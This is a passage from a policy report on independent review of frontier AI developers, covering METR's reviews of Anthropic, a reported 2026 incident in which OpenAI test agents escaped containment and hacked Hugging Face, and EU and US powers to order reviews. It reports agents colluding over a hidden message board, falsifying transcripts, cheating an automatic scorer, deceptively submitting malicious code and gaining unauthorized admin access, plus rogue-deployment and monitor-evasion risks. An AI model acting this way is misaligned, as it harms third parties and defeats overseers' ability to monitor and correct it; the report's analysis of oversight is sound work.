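The reviewers mention a better example only in passing. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on unauthorized bets that a junior trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had hidden. He acted deliberately and under ordinary oversight, and the loss was well above the threshold. The bank had failed to follow up dozens of alerts, so he probably did not need exceptional stealth to hide the bets.

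The published review contains no reply from Google DeepMind. The company had anticipated part of the criticism. Its own list of defeaters included the possibilities that models would act too fast for their overseers and that developers would watch models less closely than they watch employees. The reviewers objected that the company had neither resolved these doubts nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

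### What a developer should hand over

The reviewers ended with a long list of what they would have needed:

- The argument: the claims, the evidence and the reasoning that connects them, along with the decision they support, the weakest parts and what would overturn the conclusion.
- The system and its setting: the exact model version, tools, memory and monitors, who will use the system, for which tasks, and with how much autonomy.
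- The risks: a log of hazards with their causes and severity, the routes by which the system could cause severe harm, numerical targets, and the reasons for accepting whatever risk remains.
- The tests: the full design, prompts and tools, the pass marks and how the developer chose them, and the steps taken to draw out the model's best performance.
- Expiry: the period for which the safety case holds, and the changes to the model or its use that would end its validity.
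- Access: ideally, the chance to run tests, read logs and watch the monitors work. At a minimum, reviewers need sample logs, examples of failures and near misses, and evidence that the safeguards actually operated.

A developer may have good reasons to keep some of this evidence from the public. If so, the reviewers want the developer to disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. The US rail rule goes further and requires assessors to list everything that someone refused to provide. The six reviewers could not make such a list because they did not know which documents existed.

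### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had much more access when it reviewed Anthropic's arguments about its Claude models. It has published three such reviews, starting with *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Sabotage here means harmful action that a model takes on its own and that contributes to a later catastrophe.

| | Sabotage pilot, 2025 | Sabotage, Opus 4.6, 2026 | Automated research, Opus 4.6, 2026 |
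|---|---|---|---|
| Nonpublic material | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to a checklist, an employee interview | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to questions | Survey questions, monitoring results, an internal review, material from the earlier review |
| Anthropic's control over METR's text | Check for confidential information | Redaction and a general veto | Redaction and a general veto |
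| Changes Anthropic required | None | METR reworded one minor objection | None |
| Significant objections | Six in an earlier draft, three in the final version | Two removed after Anthropic revised its report | One removed in expectation of a revision |
| METR's conclusion | Agreed that the risk was very low | Agreed that it was very low but not negligible | Agreed that it was very low, but found the evidence inadequate |

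The pilot produced the clearest example of a review changing what the company believed. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that it had not trained the model's written reasoning to look innocent. A model trained this way might learn to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning, and monitors that read the reasoning would then miss them. Anthropic first answered that such training pressure had been negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that it might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Reviewers with only the published report could hardly have discovered this, since Anthropic's own first answer had been wrong.

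METR also tried to check whether Anthropic's answers were honest. It got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers and to contact them privately. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. One interview is weak protection against deception, and METR acknowledged that its methods would not have been adequate against a developer trying to game the review.

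In the Opus 4.6 sabotage review, METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about its tests of the model's behavior. Opus 4.6 might have behaved well because it recognized it was being tested, and the tests had also missed some misconduct. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although METR had not checked the two models in the same way.

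Anthropic's private answers did not always reassure METR. Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more likely to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Extent-of-cause reviews at nuclear plants follow the same reasoning.

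METR also commented publicly on Anthropic's redactions to the sabotage report, giving readers an outside opinion on whether the missing text mattered. It judged that disclosing any of the five redacted passages in full would have some downside for Anthropic and tell the public little more about the risk. However, it thought that some of the information in one passage could be public, and that Anthropic had labeled another imprecisely.

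The third review shows how a company's summary can mislead even a careful reviewer. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three said it was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five to clarify their answers and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In March 2026, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) corrects this statement. One of the five was the employee whose missing answer Anthropic had counted as a "no". METR learned of the error only because it reviewed the survey a second time and obtained more detail.

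The survey could not have shown that the risk was very low, even if everyone had answered, because its lowest option was "unlikely," defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen employees who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen it. METR also objected that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation of AI research, even though a model that did everything except set the direction could still speed up progress dangerously.

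METR published two reviews, one of the original text and one that allowed for Anthropic's expected revisions, and recommended that readers use the first. Readers can therefore see which criticisms disappeared and why, unlike readers of Cloud Associates' report on Diablo Canyon in the fall of 1981.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In these reviews, METR responded to arguments Anthropic had written, but it chose the questions itself for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to nonpublic information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

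METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It studied incidents of misbehavior, including some that the companies had reported to it privately, and one of its researchers tested Anthropic's monitors from inside the company. It concentrated on "rogue deployments," in which AI agents run without human knowledge or permission, and reached three conclusions:

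- Agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.
- They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.
- More robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

METR's report covered models that the companies were using internally, whereas most risk assessments cover one model at its release. A model can cause harm inside a company before the public sees it. METR also found that the companies' monitoring systems varied in quality. But its main conclusions apply to the four companies as a group and do not identify whose safeguards were weakest. A regulator deciding whether one company may continue would need findings about that company.

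METR ran a second exercise from August to October 2026. METR is funded by donations and, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, accepts no payment for this work. This avoids the problem of companies paying their reviewer, but METR still relies on them for access and free use of their models. A company that dislikes a review can decline the next one, so even an unpaid reviewer risks losing access.

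### Levels of assurance and compliance reviews

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state how much confidence they justify. Their four AI Assurance Levels start from existing practice:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current AI audits. They recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers.
- AAL-2 requires more nonpublic information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a fuller look at risks across the whole company. They propose it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
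- AAL-3 would take still less on trust. It is not yet technically or organizationally feasible.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out deception large enough to affect the result. It is not yet feasible either.

METR's reviews of Anthropic seem closest to AAL-1, and the Frontier Risk Report has some features of AAL-2. Reviewers had less access for Google DeepMind's safety case than for either of these. A regulator orders a review after losing trust in a developer, which is when it would most want a higher level of assurance than anyone can yet provide.

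Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. They want a body to audit the auditors, as the United States has for accounting firms. An audit's conclusions would lapse automatically once their main assumptions stopped being true. That would deal with the expiry problem in Google DeepMind's safety case, provided that someone monitored those assumptions.

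Homewood and colleagues made a narrower proposal in their 2025 paper, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. An outside reviewer would check whether a company follows its own safety framework, the document in which it commits to particular tests and safeguards. They suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach to each of six questions: who would do the review, what information the reviewer would use, how to assess compliance, what to publish, how the findings would affect decisions, and when to hold the review. A company could therefore start small.

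A compliance review is easier than a review of a whole safety case because the company has already written the standard. For the same reason, a company with a weak framework could pass. PwC's assessments of Facebook had a similar flaw.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, also supports outside assessment, but as a complement to developers' own testing. That view is reasonable for routine work, because developers know their models best. It is less helpful once a regulator has found the developer's testing faulty.

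### What the companies could refuse

All of these reviews were voluntary. Google DeepMind did not have to publish its safety case, Anthropic invited METR, and the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report agreed to take part. A company that expected a bad result could have stayed out, so the reviews are a poor guide to how safe the rest of the industry is.

Readers also have to trust the company's choice of what to disclose. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi welcomed Anthropic's August 2026 report for revealing alarming information it could have withheld. But this praise depended on presuming that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst.

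No company had to act on the findings either. Anthropic revised its reports several times, but it was free to ignore METR's recommendation that it monitor close to 100% of its internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, instead of 10%. At Diablo Canyon, by contrast, reviewers could keep a file open until PG&E had made the repair and they had checked it.

None of the reviews served as a hold point, either. The review of Google DeepMind's argument appeared about 11 months after the argument, which the company had expected to cover new models for only four months. METR reviewed Opus 4.6 after Anthropic had released it, and METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion about sabotage without the weeks of public use that had passed without a major incident. A reviewer deciding before release would not have had that evidence.

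## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and its outside investigators

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and announced this the next day. It then invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate the agents' behavior. Government inquiries followed the breach, but no regulator ordered this investigation, so its terms depended on what OpenAI would accept.

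### Six days in OpenAI's offices

OpenAI (2026) announced on July 29 that the investigators would publish the terms of their engagement. They published them on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI admitted three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

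The original plan was for two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, which brought the total to six, and the evidence grew along the way:

- July 29–31: They started with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from a message board the agents had improvised. At their request, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day.
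- August 5–6: They asked how OpenAI had selected the transcripts and spent more time on the existing data.
- August 15–16: OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The total was now about 1,300.

The investigators tested how much their transcripts were missing. They drew 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, then searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15 and found only three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then offered the larger set of transcripts, which METR estimated to contain a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

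If the investigators had stopped after the first visit, they would have had to rely on a minority of the evidence, which the company under investigation had selected. They learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. Cotra said the team's view of the incident had changed "in big ways" over the six days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

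The investigators could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either.

### What OpenAI kept out of scope

OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13. Nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later, so in practice it covered one week. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what their instructions were, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed.

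For everything else, the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI. It published its own technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as METR's report.

| Matter outside METR's scope | OpenAI's own account |
|---|---|
| Earlier misconduct | Agents began leaving each other messages during training in May, and an internal team noticed some of this late that month |
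| The response to warnings | On June 27 a security alert led staff to the agents' activity, but they advised that the test did not need to stop |
| The break-in to OpenAI's own systems | Between July 13 and 19, agents gained administrator access to a research computing cluster |
| The effect of training | Cheating and unauthorized communication increased during a training run that contributed to the main model |
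| Planned fixes | Stronger isolation, more monitoring of models' reasoning, and clearer rules on who can stop a run |

OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings and suggest improvements. Those advisers worked for OpenAI, whereas METR published under its own name.

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, told reporters that the investigation had covered "arguably not even the most important parts." He thought the break-in to OpenAI's own systems was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. The June 27 decision to let the test continue may matter just as much. Staff had connected the alert to the agents' message board 11 days before the events that led to the attack. Nobody had asked METR to judge OpenAI's management. At Diablo Canyon, the NRC, rather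 than the utility or its reviewers, named management as the more fundamental cause.

### OpenAI's reasons for the terms

OpenAI told the investigators that it chose June 26 as the start date because a model first gained administrator access to an internal software service that day, and July 13 as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. The transcripts supported the reason for the end date, and checking the reason for the start date was out of scope. The end date makes sense for a study of the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's reason for it does not explain why outsiders could not also study the attack on OpenAI's own systems, which began as the Hugging Face attack ended.

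On August 3, METR proposed a broader collection of records but said it could go ahead without them if its report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to limit the data, saying it would need substantial additional time to reconstruct the full set. Less than two weeks later, after the test had shown how large the gap was, OpenAI supplied a narrower version of what METR had requested.

METR praised OpenAI's staff for making time while the company's own investigation was still under way. An OpenAI spokesperson called the collaboration an important precedent and said the company would use what it had learned to better support future investigations. METR also saw value in bringing in outsiders early. Early access can conflict with complete access, but OpenAI could have addressed this by agreeing in advance to a second, longer stage.

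### Changes to the report

METR could describe the scope and general terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other nonpublic information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR told readers that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where marked.

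OpenAI also commented on matters other than confidentiality. In response, METR made corrections and revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone over several rounds in August. Readers know about these edits but have no list of comments and revisions like the one the NRC required at Diablo Canyon.

METR acknowledged in a footnote that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents. It wrote that these considerations had affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its substantive claims. This admission is evidence that the risk of losing access can influence even an unpaid reviewer.

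### AI tools that believed the agents

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

Wijk described the AI analysis as "very credulous." The tools often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis tool did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second tool check the case, and it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents had approved the submission.

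The tools also made simpler mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR expected that it had missed other errors. It saw no sign that the tools were lying but could not rule it out, and it worried that reading about agents colluding might make a model more likely to collude. A model from another developer might have missed different things, but using one could have required OpenAI to show the transcripts to a competitor's system.

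METR thought a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but METR could not have done a similar investigation in six days without AI. A regulator that wants humans to check more of the evidence would have to allow months instead of days.

The investigators also listed facts they could not establish:

- Whether the agents had altered the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified results. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but better falsification would be harder to notice. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents had gained access that might have let them edit it, though METR thought it unlikely that they had.
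- Whether any agent had made a serious attempt to deceive people. The scans found only rare and weak signs, but METR said they could have missed a few stronger cases.
- Whether other models had played a small part in the attack.
- Why a large share of the agents had all stopped at about the same time early on July 12.

### From describing the behavior to finding its cause

On July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would first establish what the models had done, under what conditions and with what reasoning, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause, asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would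 reliably address it. METR thought a full investigation might take weeks or months, but a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

The work at OpenAI covered most of the first part and none of the second. It also did not address whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents, which nuclear inspectors would treat as a question of extent of condition.

Even the narrow investigation produced a somewhat different account of the agents' motives from OpenAI's. OpenAI wrote that agents trying to look up solutions online were a primary driver of the incident. METR concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it. OpenAI also described the agents' interest in the scorer, so the disagreement is partly one of emphasis, but it affects which corrective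 action would work. Hiding the answers better could stop agents that are looking for them, but not agents trying to make cheating look legitimate.

Anthropic gave METR broader terms for an inquiry into its own incidents. It had disclosed in July that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during tests, and it identified a fourth incident in September. It had reviewed 141,006 test sessions after the OpenAI breach but had missed some, including the fourth incident. METR would be able to read transcripts from outside the incident periods and speak to employees, who had permission to share confidential information, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The agreement was to run for eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it.

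Access to transcripts from other periods matters because Anthropic's first search for similar incidents was incomplete. At OpenAI, METR could not have checked for misconduct outside the agreed dates. But Anthropic still had to consent to any extension, so it could end the inquiry while questions remained open.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to go further by bringing in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as employees. They could watch a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk directly to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). They could also report incidents and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.

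An embedded evaluator could notice problems that a visiting reviewer would not know to ask about. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI in late May, for example, might have heard that an agent was leaving messages for other agents. But an evaluator who works beside the same people for months may start to share their assumptions, as the consultants at Oroville came to accept the cracks in the spillway as normal.

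On September 18, Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company that was already its business partner, as its first embedded evaluator and said it would pay for the work directly. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent." According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum conditions are that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds.

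The letter's condition on payment would not by itself prevent Anthropic from paying Accenture, as long as the fee did not depend on the results. The condition on other business is harder for Accenture to meet. A consultancy that helps companies adopt AI could lose that work by criticizing the developer it partners with, even if its evaluation fee were guaranteed. For the same reason, the OCC examines what other work a consultant does for a bank.

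Anthropic argued that the work was too urgent to wait for a better funding system. In the long run, it wants the money to come from governments or a pool. It also acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reported that the deal is not exclusive and that Accenture will also work with other AI developers. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic but give it more commercial ties to the industry it is supposed to judge.

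A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out its own criteria, under which evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This differs from the test in the letter. A company as large as Accenture could do a good deal of business with Anthropic without depending on it, and still not want to lose that business.

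Anthropic also announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Some critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, doubted that METR was independent, since it has connections to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. According to METR, neither AI companies nor their executives fund it. Few people understand these models, so personal ties are hard to avoid, as they were among the seismic engineers at Diablo Canyon.

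Two reviews published that fall show how much METR's terms with Anthropic could vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only Anthropic's internal report as evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it made no redactions. The terms predated the new access, and METR expected later terms to differ.

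The second review came out in November, after an 11-week study (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). This time METR had extensive nonpublic data. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that text had been redacted and whether any finding depended on it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

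OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said his company would give outside evaluators similar access. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it says companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That brief description could cover anything from a few days of supervised reading to a permanent team with an employee's access. The word "partner" also suggests that each company will choose its own evaluator.

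### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and called this a "breach of trust," according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, as thezvi reported in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but it did not say publicly what the information was.

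According to Korbak, OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

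Outsiders cannot tell who is right. An employee who is supposed to talk to a reviewer can still reveal something the company has good reason to protect, and OpenAI may have had evidence that it could not publish. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety group, but did not connect the firings to the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak's account makes that connection. If a communication protocol had required a record of each exchange, both sides could have checked what was shared.

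The investigation shows why a reviewer needs to talk to staff. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how the company had selected the first transcripts. This helped METR judge what might be missing. One researcher helped METR examine 18.8 million other entries from the system that held the message board, and they found no sign of further messages. Another mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why the agents had cooperated without permission. METR could not pursue this because the causes of the behavior were outside the investigation's scope, but OpenAI later wrote that it believed the unauthorized communication had started in the same way.

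A reviewer could hardly have requested a document about that training without knowing that the training might matter. Employees offer such leads only if they feel safe doing so, which is why the NRC ordered separate oversight of how Millstone's managers treated workers who raised concerns. The three researchers feared that their dismissal would discourage former colleagues from speaking openly. That could happen even if OpenAI was justified in dismissing them, because employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell what they are allowed to say to a reviewer. Anthropic gave its staff advance permission to share confidential information with METR, which reduces this uncertainty but also depends on the company keeping its word.

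## Legal powers to order a review of an AI developer

OpenAI could set the dates and questions for METR's investigation because no authority had ordered one. Several authorities later made their own inquiries, but few had the power to impose an outside review. The European Commission, the EU's executive, comes closest to having this power because it can appoint experts to evaluate an AI model without the developer's consent. In the United States, the FTC might obtain a review through a settlement, while state laws on frontier AI mostly require disclosure or scheduled audits.

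### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission three main powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these companies since August 2, 2026.

1. Documents. Article 91 lets the Commission request the records that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they have complied.
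2. Evaluation. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, especially after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel of independent experts.
3. Measures. Article 93 lets the Commission tell a developer to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has exposed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

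The Commission can start an evaluation without proving a violation. It could therefore use one either as an ordered review after a developer's account of its safety work proves inadequate or as a precaution. A developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

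*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted by the European Commission on July 20, 2026, sets the rules for evaluations. The Commission picks the experts through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from its scientific panel. The developer does not hire them, and the regulation has no provision for charging the developer. Britain's FCA also hires the reviewer itself in a minority of its skilled person reviews, but the firm still pays.

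When it judges an expert's independence, the Commission must consider:

- any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider;
- any contracts with the developer, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months;
- any earlier evaluations that the expert has done for the Commission.

These are factors to weigh, and none automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban could exclude METR, for example, because of its 2026 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The 12-month period is shorter than the three years the OCC examines for bank consultants, and the regulation does not mention how much of an expert's income comes from the industry.

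A developer can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves a lack of independence or expertise. This strict standard would make it hard for a developer to use objections to get rid of a demanding reviewer.

The access is broader than what METR had at OpenAI. The Commission can ask for the model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), access to the computers that host it, and the ability to change the system's state during a test. This access can match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators are testing. At Comanche Peak, by contrast, Cygna told the utility which documents it planned to review.

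The text is weaker on access to people, because Articles 91 and 92 cover documents and models but do not mention interviews with staff. For products that a company builds on its own model, a separate article lets the AI Office interview people and inspect premises, as Mondaq explains. For the model itself, the Commission may have to rely on written questions or on a "structured dialogue" with the developer. Written questions would be a poor substitute for conversations like those METR had with OpenAI's researchers, which gave it leads.

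The regulation also has no protocol for communication between the developer and the experts during the evaluation. It does not settle whether the developer may comment on the experts' drafts or whether anyone must record their conversations. The developer's formal chance to reply comes later, if the Commission issues preliminary findings that could lead to a fine. The developer then has at least 21 days to submit up to 50 pages of comments.

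### What can follow an evaluation

If an evaluation finds a risk, the developer can offer to reduce it, and the Commission can make that offer binding and close the proceedings. It can reopen them if the developer breaks its commitments, the measures do not work, the information behind the decision was misleading, or the model's risks change significantly. The last ground partly solves the problem of a safety case that nobody updates as the model improves.

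In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the EU market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. This power could serve as a hold point if the Commission made release depend on stated results, but the regulation does not require this. It also would not stop a developer from training the model or using it internally, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test.

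### The requests of autumn 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29. In one set, it asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office judged insufficient.

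On November 6 the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Companies must report serious incidents, but Virkkunen said her officials had learned of some from the press, and that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

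The scientific panel contributed questions too. The companies had to list every instance in which a model had breached containment and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Nuclear inspectors would call these questions about extent of condition and corrective action. However, the Commission was relying on the companies' own answers, and Anthropic's first search had missed an incident.

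On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. The Commission had therefore used its power to request information but had not yet sent in experts. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent investigation after an incident, so the Commission is not obliged to send them.

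The Commission may also face a challenge in court. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. A Commission official gave a narrower reading in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the escapes as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research.

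If the lawyers are right, the Commission can evaluate models on the market but not the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If the official is right, the Commission can evaluate that model, but only because it escaped. Neither reading would let the Commission check how well a developer contains its test models before one escapes.

### The FTC's demands

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena it uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency also planned to make senior executives testify.

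The FTC can investigate a company it suspects of treating consumers unfairly or deceptively. Its own staff examine the evidence at this stage, without an outside reviewer. If they find a violation, the agency can sue, as it has over lax protection of consumers' data, or settle. A settlement with an AI developer could, like Facebook's, include an outside assessor whom the developer proposes and the FTC approves.

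The FTC would first need to identify a violation of consumer law. A false public statement about a model's safeguards might qualify. An unreleased model's attack on another company would be harder to treat as a violation, because the victims did not buy or use the developer's product. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has nevertheless suggested that developers should be liable when agents they have instructed in cybersecurity tests go on to hack others, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

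In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required a medical laboratory to run a reasonable data security program, because the order did not tell the company specifically what to do or stop doing. An order that told an AI developer to test its models adequately could fail for the same reason. The FTC would do better to specify the tests, records and repairs that it wants an assessor to check, and it could also negotiate a hold point.

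### A federal task force without a regulator's powers

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, on October 4, 2026, and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee advanced AI. Days later, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed visa applications on a real State Department website, the task force told developers they must report incidents immediately and repair any harm. It put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing the reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

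The instruction sounded mandatory, but reports of it mentioned no penalty or way to monitor compliance, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* explains that the task force is not a regulator and that no federal law required AI developers to report such incidents. An official could ask a company to accept an outside review but could not cite a law requiring it.

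On October 16, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing (summarized in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). They recommend independent external auditors and advise companies to start or resume work only when their leadership is satisfied with a risk assessment. This condition resembles a hold point, except that the company itself decides when work can proceed.

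Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, has suggested that outside auditors could report to a company's board while officials keep the ability to verify compliance and take enforcement action, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. If the auditors reported only to the board, officials would see the findings after the company did. The NRC had prevented that delay at Millstone.

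Officials would also need the capacity to check what auditors told them. Delo puts the annual budget of the main federal center for testing AI at only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute.

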